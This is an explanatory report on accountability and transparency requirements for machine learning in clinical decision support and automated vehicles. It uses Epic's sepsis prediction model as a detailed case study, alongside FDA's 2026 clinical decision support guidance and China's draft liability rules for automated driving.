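# Accountability and transparency requirements for machine learning in clinical decision support and autonomous vehicles

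## What transparency and accountability mean when a model advises or drives

Machine learning builds software from examples. Engineers give a program many past cases with known answers, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. The result is called a model. Hospitals use models to find tumours on scans and to predict which patients will deteriorate, and carmakers use them to recognise lanes, pedestrians and traffic lights. A wrong output in either field can injure or kill, so regulators, clinicians, accident investigators and courts demand transparency and accountability from the people who build and use these systems. Transparency means making available what a given person needs to judge a system, which may be its purpose, its data, its tested performance, the reasons for an output or a record of events. Accountability means that an identified party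 must explain and justify its conduct to another party, which can judge that conduct and impose consequences.

### Software that advises a clinician

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* includes an example from breast screening at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Constance Lehman, the hospital's chief of breast imaging, said that a model processes all 50,000 screening mammograms done there each year and the radiologist receives the result. The radiologist still decides whether to call the patient back.

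Clinical decision support (CDS) is older than machine learning. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann et al., 2020) distinguishes conventional systems, which match a patient's characteristics against a stored body of knowledge, from newer ones, which apply a model trained on patient data. The difference affects anyone who has to check the advice. A pharmacist who gets a conventional system's warning about two drugs can look up the interaction behind it, but a trained model's score comes from fitted numbers, with no such entry to look up.

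### Who is driving at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Discussions of automated cars commonly use six levels defined by SAE International, an engineering association. They run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere, in all conditions). Levels 2 to 4 raise most of the questions about responsibility. The table draws on *Levels of Automation*, a summary from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Its examples come from *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public education handout from PAVE.

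| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Drives and monitors throughout | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Handles all of the driving under limited conditions | Stays available and takes over on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4 | Handles all of the driving within a limited area | Rides | Local driverless taxi |

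A quasi-autonomous vehicle (Levels 2 and 3) steers, brakes and accelerates itself, but a human must supervise or be ready to take over. An automated driving system (Level 3 and above) performs the whole driving task within set conditions without human supervision. Waymo's robotaxis are the familiar Level 4 example, which *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) also uses.

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns the level to the feature in use at that moment, not to the car, so a crash investigator must first establish what was switched on. The levels also describe the role that the design gives each party, regardless of what that party does, so a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. *Driving Automation Definitions* explains in plain language that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving.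 In practice, a Level 2 driver may touch nothing for many minutes and then have a second or two to notice that the car has made a mistake.

SAE's levels are an engineering classification, so lawmakers must decide separately who pays and who is fined. China is doing so in a draft traffic law submitted to the national legislature on 25 August 2026. 武 (2026), in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任*, reported that the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations that happen while an automated driving system is active. Cars with only Level 2 features would stay under the ordinary rules, with the driver responsible. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, read the draft as a move towards SAE's dividing line at Level 3. 武 also noted worry in the industry about systems that switch themselves off just before a crash, which would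 formally return control to a person who has no time to react.

For now, most of the practical problems arise with systems below Level 3. According to 郑 (2026), in *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, Chinese officials say that 70.5% of new cars sold in 2026 have Level 2 systems, while the first Level 3 models run only in designated areas.

### Accurate on average, wrong in odd places

Developers usually report a model's quality as the share of test cases it gets right. That figure is an average of the model's accuracy on each group of cases, weighted by the group's size. Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans and gets 98% right. If all 200 errors fall among 400 scans from one older machine, the model misreads half the scans from that machine, but its overall accuracy is still 98%.

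It is hard to predict where such pockets lie, because training rewards any regularity that helps match the answers, whether or not it is relevant. Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft, gives an example in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026). Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. The error is easy to understand once someone has seen it, since the moon is round, yellowish and high up, but few testers would have thought to look for it.

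In a well-known medical case, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, yet ranked patients with asthma as being at lower risk than those without it. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. The network had learned a real pattern in the records, but a hospital that used its scores to decide who could go home would have sent away people in danger.

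A model is a black box if a user cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Engineers can inspect every calculation inside such a model, but according to Buijsman this does not help much, because there are too many calculations to survey and a person cannot tell what any single one means.

### An actor and a forum

"Accountability" is used more loosely in politics, where it can mean almost any virtue of government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), likened the word to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed a narrower definition. An actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A disciplinary tribunal that hears a doctor over a missed cancer meets every part of this definition.

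According to Bovens, being held to account differs from merely handing over information because it can lead to consequences. Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability. A carmaker that posts crash statistics on its website has been transparent, but no particular body has to read them, question them or act on them.

Bovens had the public bodies of the European Union in mind, but his definition also fits hospitals and carmakers fairly well, except on the question of who the actor is. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes the vehicle itself as the party that a person calls to account. A car can supply a record of events, but it cannot be fined by a court or lose a professional licence, so under Bovens's definition the actor has to be the driver, the operator or the manufacturer. In medicine, too, the actor cannot be the AI system.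 *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) reports observations of breast cancer screening and treatment planning meetings, where clinicians continually made themselves accountable to colleagues and to their organisation. Clinicians draw on any account an AI system gives of its output when giving their own, and their own standing is at risk.

Often so many people have contributed to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The outcome of a single alert on a ward depends on the people who collected the training data, the company that built the model, the hospital managers who chose the alarm threshold and the nurse who saw the alert. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole accountable, or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, as medical tribunals do. China's draft law holds the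 organisation accountable for Level 3 and the individual driver for Level 2.

### Four audiences for transparency

Bovens also describes a problem of many eyes, in which one actor answers to several forums that want different information and apply different standards. For medical and driving software, it helps to distinguish four audiences by what each must decide and when.

At the moment of decision, a radiologist needs to know what the model's score means, how far to trust it for this patient and whether the patient resembles the people the developer tested the model on. A driver needs to know whether they or the car is driving and what the car has failed to detect. At 110 kilometres an hour a car covers about 30 metres every second, so any message to the driver must be very short.

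A hospital or fleet operator has weeks to choose a product. It needs to know the product's intended use, the origin of its training data, its test results on similar patients or roads, and its known weaknesses. Explanations of single outputs are of little use at this stage, because even a thousand sensible-looking explanations do not show the product's error rate.

Regulators must judge a product across all its users and against its competitors. To do this, they need to see test methods, software changes and complete incident reports, including material the company would never publish. They also need the power to check whether the reports are true.

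The investigator or injured person asks about one event after it has happened. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate this with the "Molly problem", a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. An unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. The main clues to the cause are then what the car observed and which rules and signs it acted on, and these are available only if someone designed the car to save them.

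Giving information to one audience therefore does little for the others. An injured person cannot see a regulator's confidential file, and a dashboard message is gone by the time an investigator arrives. Buijsman argues that information about a system's goals, performance and biases lets people object to the system as a whole, but someone who thinks their own case went wrong also needs the reasons for that decision.

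### Why people ask for both

The hidden failures described above are one reason to require transparency and accountability. If developers cannot foresee where a model will go wrong, some errors will be discovered only when it is used on patients or public roads. People in those settings must be able to notice an error, and someone must be obliged to fix it.

Human oversight is another reason to require transparency. Many rules permit a risky system only if a human makes the final decision, but a person who cannot judge the system's output can do little more than sign off on it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, makes this problem worse. The US Food and Drug Administration has used the concept in deciding which clinical software to regulate.

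*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) cites Burton and colleagues, who see several gaps in accountability when a human and a system share decisions. The manufacturer may never have had a complete specification of what the system should do. After an accident, it may remain unclear whether the human or the system was at fault and, separately, who must compensate the injured. Some philosophers doubt that responsibility is ever truly missing in such cases, but Buijsman points out that a black-box model makes it much harder to give reasons afterwards.

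The developer earns from each sale while the patient or pedestrian bears the injury, and a developer that can blame the clinician or the driver has less financial reason to spend on prevention. Liability law can shift the cost of injuries back to the developer. Tian Yongwei, a lawyer whom 郑 quotes on guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, explains that a manufacturer must pay, even without fault, once the claimant shows that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the crash. Where a sleeping driver and an alarm that failed to sound both contributed, the court divides the damages between the driver and the manufacturer. The evidence of a defect is largely data that the car recorded, so without transparency towards the injured person, this liability has little practical effect.

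### Is tested accuracy enough?

Not everyone agrees that transparency has to include explanations. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should take priority over explainability in medicine. As Buijsman presents the argument, doctors often lack a theory of why a treatment works (they prescribed aspirin for generations before anyone knew its mechanism), and people are poor at explaining their own decisions, so it is odd to hold software to a higher standard. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain leaves some patients undiagnosed and puts others through needless tests, and those who would still choose it are accused of "lethal prejudice".

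This position still requires a good deal of transparency. Someone must test the model on the exact task it will perform and show the results to buyers and regulators, but no one has to explain each output. The position also assumes that making a model explainable reduces its accuracy, but the studies Buijsman cites find no clear inverse relation between the two.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, and that designers have reason to take this preference into account. Their argument is partly about adoption, since a tool can't help patients if doctors ignore it.

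Buijsman's own reply goes deeper because it accepts London's standard, better outcomes, and argues that a model's accuracy does not settle them. Once a human acts on the output, the share of correct final decisions is

*a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

where *a* is the model's accuracy, *f* the share of its correct outputs that the human ends up following, and *c* the share of its errors that the human puts right. Take invented figures: a model with 90% accuracy, and a user who follows 98% of its correct outputs and catches 60% of its errors. Together they get 94.2% right. That is complementary performance, a human and a model doing better together than either does alone, provided the user alone would score lower. Now raise the model's accuracy to 95% and let the user relax, so that they catch only 10% of the errors. The result drops to 93.6%, less than the model would score by itself.

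Buijsman describes a similar result from an experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of a model. Recruiters with an 85% accurate model did worse, spent less time and clicked less than those with a 75% accurate one. People can also rely on a model too little. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to spot deceptive hotel reviews, then showed them the output of a model that was 86% accurate. Participants who disagreed with it kept their own answer 72% of the time, and their accuracy was 53.9%, against 55.5% without the model. These tasks differ from hospital work, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But nobody can work out *f* and *c* from a model's test results.

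How much this objection weighs against London depends on the human's role. The case for relying on tested accuracy is strongest in a Level 4 taxi, where no human checks the model's output before the car acts on it, and reasons matter mainly to developers, regulators and investigators. The case is weakest for a radiologist or a Level 2 driver, whose job is to catch the model's errors. Buijsman also grants that the objection does not rule out a black-box model that still produces better results in practice. The resulting advice is to avoid setups in which a human merely checks outputs, and to give models a supporting role that leaves people able to explain the decision themselves.

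### Explanations produced after the fact

Omeiza and colleagues use "explanation" to mean information that someone can understand as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. Explanations of black-box models are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. Feature importance methods score each input by how much it influenced the output, and for a scan they typically produce a coloured map of the influential pixels. Example-based methods show past cases that the model treats as similar and how those cases turned out. Counterfactuals describe a change in the input that would have changed the output, such as a lower blood pressure that would not have triggered the alarm.

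Each type of explanation raises the question of faithfulness, or how closely it reflects what actually produced the output. A coloured patch over a tumour shows where the influential pixels are but not how the model used them, and a radiologist who already suspects a tumour will readily fill in the missing reason. In most of the experiments that Buijsman reviews, feature scores and counterfactuals improved people's decisions little or not at all, though explanations tailored to make checking easier did better in a few.

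## A sepsis alarm used in hospitals before outsiders had tested it

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. About 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year and about 270,000 die, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise at first, so hospitals want software that monitors every patient's record and warns staff a few hours ahead. Epic Systems, one of the largest US suppliers of electronic health records, sold such a tool, and by 2021 the organisations using it ran hundreds of hospitals. That June, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the tool.

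### A score every 15 minutes

The Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. It multiplies each input from the health record, such as a vital sign, a laboratory result or an order for antibiotics, by a fixed weight, then adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

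The software recalculated the score about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose a threshold, and when a patient's score reached it, an alert prompted a clinician to consider sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. A committee at Michigan Medicine, the university's medical centre, chose 6.

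Epic's internal documentation put the model's area under the curve (AUC) at 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In an Epic report described in CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk*, 16% of alerts were correct at a low threshold and 50% at a much higher one.

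So Epic had not hidden the false alarms from its customers, but the figures were its own, and it kept its accuracy measurements on a website for customers. Epic also gave hospitals financial incentives to use its algorithms, according to a STAT News investigation summarised in *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

### Seven false alarms for each true one

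Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis from clinical criteria and diagnostic codes, then checked how well the model's scores had predicted it. The AUC was 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported.

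An AUC summarizes a model's performance across all possible thresholds, but a ward uses only one. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, and the model gave no alert in 1,709 of them. That leaves 843 true alarms (2,552 − 1,709) and 6,128 false ones (6,971 − 843).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
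| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The usual measures of an alarm are ratios of these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert: 843 of 2,552, or 33%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were right: 843 of 6,971, or 12%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who set off no alert: 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%.
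- Negative predictive value is the share of patients without an alert who did not have sepsis: 29,775 of 31,484, or 95%. This sounds reassuring, but 93% of all the patients had no sepsis anyway.

Over the ten and a half months of the study, the alarm flagged an average of about 22 patients a day across the hospital. Two or three of them had sepsis or later developed it. Another five patients a day developed sepsis without an alert. A flagged patient had a 12% chance of sepsis, compared with 7% for patients in general, so the alarm did provide some information. But staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. If they had rechecked patients each time the score crossed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to check 109 to find one case.

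The study excluded hospitalizations in which the system could alert staff, so these counts are of alerts the threshold would have produced, not alerts that nurses saw. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, in the first weeks of the pandemic, after nurses reported too many of them.

Clinicians treated most of the 843 patients with true alarms in time, giving antibiotics before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Only the other 183 alarms would have given staff new information, which is one useful warning for every 38 flagged patients. Roughly 680 more patients had late antibiotics and no alert, so the model flagged only about a fifth of the people whom clinicians were slow to treat.

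### Scores from before the doctors suspected sepsis

The 2021 study counted any score from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, but doctors often act earlier than that. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at ten o'clock and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The order for antibiotics is one of the model's inputs, so at a quarter past ten the score rises and an alert appears. At eleven the patient meets the formal definition. By the study's measure, the model gave 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor had already suspected sepsis and ordered treatment before the alert.

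Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's accuracy came from cases like this. They examined 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and recorded when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as signs that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

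| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the definition was met and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When a warning would have been useful, the model ranked patients no better than chance, and 19 of every 20 alerts were false. Researchers call this problem label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer. The title of the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) compares it to copying from the doctors.

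Leakage does not explain the whole drop, because the record holds less data early in a stay and any model would do worse. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that Epic's model depended more on what the clinicians were doing.

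Epic's training method helps explain the dependence. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told interviewers that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and had set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although hospitals most need help with the cases clinicians miss. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. A hospital that read "0.76 to 0.83" without that definition could not have known what the figures measured.

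The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it in two county emergency departments and found a sensitivity of 14.7%, a positive predictive value of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes.

### Epic's replies

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It also said they had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team willing to check many patients, and that a higher one would have spared ward doctors and nurses many false alarms. This is true, but the threshold they used, 6, was within Epic's own suggested range, and a higher one would have missed even more sepsis cases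 than the two-thirds missed at 6. The AUC would still have been 0.63.

Epic also pointed out that the model would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The researchers used the same 183 patients as evidence of how little the model added. Whether 183 warnings justify 6,128 false alarms depends on how much staff time each false alarm takes and whether nurses begin to ignore the alerts.

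The best evidence in the company's favour came from a hospital that compared deaths before and after it switched the alerts on. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe this study by Cull and colleagues as the only one to show a potential improvement in outcomes with the model. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are alert to sepsis record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve. Burgin and colleagues, whom Kamran's team cite, found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner with the model than without it.

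Epic responded to the criticism about secrecy by saying that administrators at customer hospitals could see the model's full formula and all its inputs. It also told Pew that the Michigan team had overlooked two published studies of the model's performance.

### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Epic also replaced its old definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported, citing company documents, that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and that Epic now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use. The new model adds together many small decision trees, each of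 which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, so it is harder to interpret than a list of weights.

The new version is also more accurate. Currey and Tarabichi tested it in an emergency department in 2025 and found an AUC of 0.90, against 0.77 for the old version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. For scores recorded before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, it was still 0.80 to 0.90, much better than the old version, which had failed this test. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy silently at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and measured an AUC of 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 in Epic's own validation.

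Most alerts are still false. In the four-system study, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of cases.

The results can look worse when each prediction is judged separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the untuned version in two ways at three hospitals near Boston. Using only the highest score from each stay, as most studies do, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, as staff see them, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. The four-system study also found lower AUCs for individual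 predictions, but they were still 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Local tuning may explain part of the difference.

Across the four systems, the median alert came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before patients met that definition. Some of the alerts would therefore reach a doctor who already wanted to treat the patient.

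### What each audience lacked

Clinicians needed to know that an alert meant roughly a one-in-eight chance of sepsis, and that the absence of an alert did little to rule it out. An explanation of a single alert would not have told them this. A logistic regression is easy to explain faithfully, since each input's contribution is its weight times its value. The screen could have correctly listed a fast pulse, a high white cell count and an order for antibiotics, but a similar list could have appeared for a false alarm. For the 1,709 missed cases there was no alert to explain. A doctor who saw "antibiotics ordered" on the list might have suspected that the model was relying on clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, but it took an analysis of the timing of orders across thousands of stays to show how far the model depended on them.

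Hospitals had the formula and the vendor's accuracy figures, but not the error rates for their own patients, which could not be worked out from the formula. These rates vary between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Michigan could work out its own rates because it had the records and the statisticians, which a small hospital may not have. A later US rule required vendors to give hospitals 31 items of information about such models, but hospitals still need to test the models on their own patients.

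The Food and Drug Administration had not reviewed the tool, and Pew noted that no central reporting was required if faulty software led to poor care. That has begun to change for some products. In May 2026, a competitor announced the agency's first clearance of a continuous AI sepsis monitor, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*.

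A family asking why no one had caught a relative's sepsis was in an even weaker position, because only Epic's customers could see the company's accuracy documents and there was no independent test to cite until 2021. The Michigan researchers filled part of the role of Bovens's forum by questioning the vendor's figures and passing judgement in public, but they could not order anyone to stop using the model. In August 2025, three years after Epic released the replacement, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original.

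## The FDA test: can a clinician check the recommendation?

A sepsis alarm and a drug-interaction warning may run in the same hospital record system, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the alarm as a medical device and the warning as ordinary software. A device may need FDA's review before developers can sell it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the federal device law lists the conditions for this exclusion. The most demanding is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

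FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current reading of that section. FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace the 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Guidance has no legal force of its own, but developers can use it to see which products FDA intends to pursue.

### Four criteria

To escape device regulation, software must meet all four of the criteria in the table. The examples come from FDA's guidance.

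| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Uses a radiologist's written report | Measures a nodule on a CT scan |
| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses a single glucose result from the laboratory | Uses a stream of readings from a glucose monitor |
| 3. Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Ranks treatment options for a patient's arthritis | Calculates an insulin dose for the patient to take |
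| 4. Lets the professional independently review the basis, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation | Shows how a patient's record matches a kidney disease guideline | Lists follow-up options without disclosing the inputs |

FDA applies the criteria to each function separately, so a single product can contain both exempt and regulated parts.

In many cases, the type of input determines whether software is a device, however clearly its maker explains it. The mammography model at Massachusetts General is a device because it analyses images. FDA reads "pattern" broadly, so hourly pulse and oxygen readings form a pattern, while routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not. Software that advises patients or their carers also falls outside the exemption. The exemption therefore mainly covers software that works from the written record and advises professionals.

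### What the clinician must be able to see

For criterion 4, FDA (2026) recommends four kinds of information, though developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

The software or its labelling should state the intended use, including which professionals should use it and for which patients. A doctor treating a child can then see that the tool is meant for adults. Under FDA's test, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet criterion 4.

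The developer should also identify the required inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be. One of FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, based on age and average daily steps. The tool displays the step count, the dates of measurement and the method of collection. A doctor who knows that the patient didn't wear the step counter for a week can discount the result.

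FDA also expects a plain-language description of the method, the data and the validation, even when the software is complex or proprietary. The description of the method can be general, and FDA lists machine learning among the acceptable approaches. The description of the data should let clinicians judge whether the patients in it resemble their own. The validation results should show how well the software performed in clinical studies and identify any patient groups for whom its performance varied widely or was untested.

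The last item is specific to the patient, whereas the earlier information is the same for every patient. The output should show the relevant facts about that patient and any problems with the data, such as a missing laboratory result or an implausible value. FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the patient, for example which facts in the record matched which lines of a guideline.

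FDA's example of a tool that fails the test suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The tool reads the radiologist's report and other parts of the record, so it avoids the ban on images. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, published summary performance figures and stated the intended use, which is not urgent. FDA still classes it as a device, for three reasons. The developer does not adequately disclose the inputs. It does not say whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or how the cases were spread across sites, breast density and ethnicity. The doctor also can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

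The last of these objections amounts to a demand for an explanation of each output. The developer of a black-box model would probably meet it with a post-hoc method such as feature scores. FDA sets no test of faithfulness, so a developer could list plausible variables without showing that they drove the output. The developer usually doesn't have to show that clinicians use the information, either. The statutory test is whether the developer *intends* the software to enable review, and FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases".

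### One risk score, three versions

An example in the guidance shows how small changes can determine whether software counts as a medical device. The basic version predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a heart hormone. A second version uses the same data to predict an event within the next 24 hours. A third adds data on genetic variants that have no established relevance to the recommendation.

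| Version | Treatment by FDA |
|---|---|
| Future risk from familiar inputs | FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| Risk within the next 24 hours | Device, subject to oversight |
| Adds genetic variants of unestablished relevance | Device, subject to oversight |

The basic version gives a single specific output, which would normally fail criterion 3. FDA uses enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means the agency does not enforce its requirements for the software, but does not declare it exempt. A doctor can check the score against well-known risk factors and has weeks or months to do so.

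With the 24-hour version, the doctor has the same inputs but little time to examine them. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that FDA has not said how long a prediction window must be to avoid this problem. FDA's other examples narrow the range only a little. FDA exercises enforcement discretion for a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A tool that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily readings is a device because it supports time-critical decisions, but FDA gives no time window for it.

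The version with genetic data fails because no guideline or accepted study connects the variants to the recommendation, so a doctor cannot check it even with enough time. It also fails criterion 1, because FDA counts sets of genetic variants as patterns. FDA still exempts some software that uses genetic data, such as a tool that lists the approved treatments after the doctor enters the result of an authorised test for a lung cancer mutation.

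The unfamiliar variants might well make the predictions more accurate. FDA does not rule that out, but the developer would have to prove it to the agency. Here the US rules come close to London's position that tested accuracy can substitute for an explanation, except that a regulator examines the tests.

### Why urgency defeats the exemption

FDA bases its reasoning on automation bias. FDA distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. It says the bias grows in urgent situations because the user has no time to weigh other information. In practice, a doctor with two minutes and a page of documentation will either follow the alert or ignore it.

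FDA classes software as a device under criteria 3 and 4 if it analyses a patient's record to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a professional. An alarm that requires a quick response, such as Epic's sepsis alarm, fails the test even if its developer explains every score.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by Cooley, a law firm that advises developers, objects that FDA still supports this concern with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute. It adds that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their careers. The objection to the citation is fair, since one paper from outside medicine is little support for a rule that decides which hospital software needs review. But the rule doesn't depend entirely on automation bias. Even a clinician who isn't prone to over-relying on software needs time to read about its inputs and validation,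 and may not have it in an emergency.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA left open when a decision counts as "time critical", a question the 2022 version had already raised. A developer may reasonably complain that this is both the vaguest part of the rule and the part where a mistake has the worst consequences.

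### What changed in 2026

Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid regulation. Developers whose tools found only one sensible treatment therefore had an incentive to list a second that no doctor would choose. The 2026 guidance removes that incentive by extending enforcement discretion to single recommendations when only one option is clinically appropriate. It also treats risk scores more leniently, as the cardiovascular example shows.

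Cooley says single-recommendation software can count as "non-device", but FDA's text offers it only enforcement discretion. Enforcement discretion reflects FDA's current intentions, which the agency can change without a vote in Congress, so a developer relying on it has weaker protection than one whose software meets all four criteria.

FDA also broadened its reading of "medical information". In 2022, the term covered the kind of information that commonly comes up in a clinical conversation. It now also covers less familiar information if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to the patient's care.

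FDA moved most of its discussion of time-critical decisions and automation bias from criterion 3 to criterion 4, but Covington concludes that the agency's overall approach to urgent software remains the same. The National Law Review noticed a leftover reference under criterion 3 in the 6 January text and suggested it might be an oversight. On 29 January, FDA deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to make the text consistent.

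### Who does the checking

The four criteria determine whether clinicians or FDA check the software. Clinicians check the recommendations of exempt software for each patient. For software that clinicians cannot check, the developer must satisfy FDA before sale, often by showing that the product is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market.

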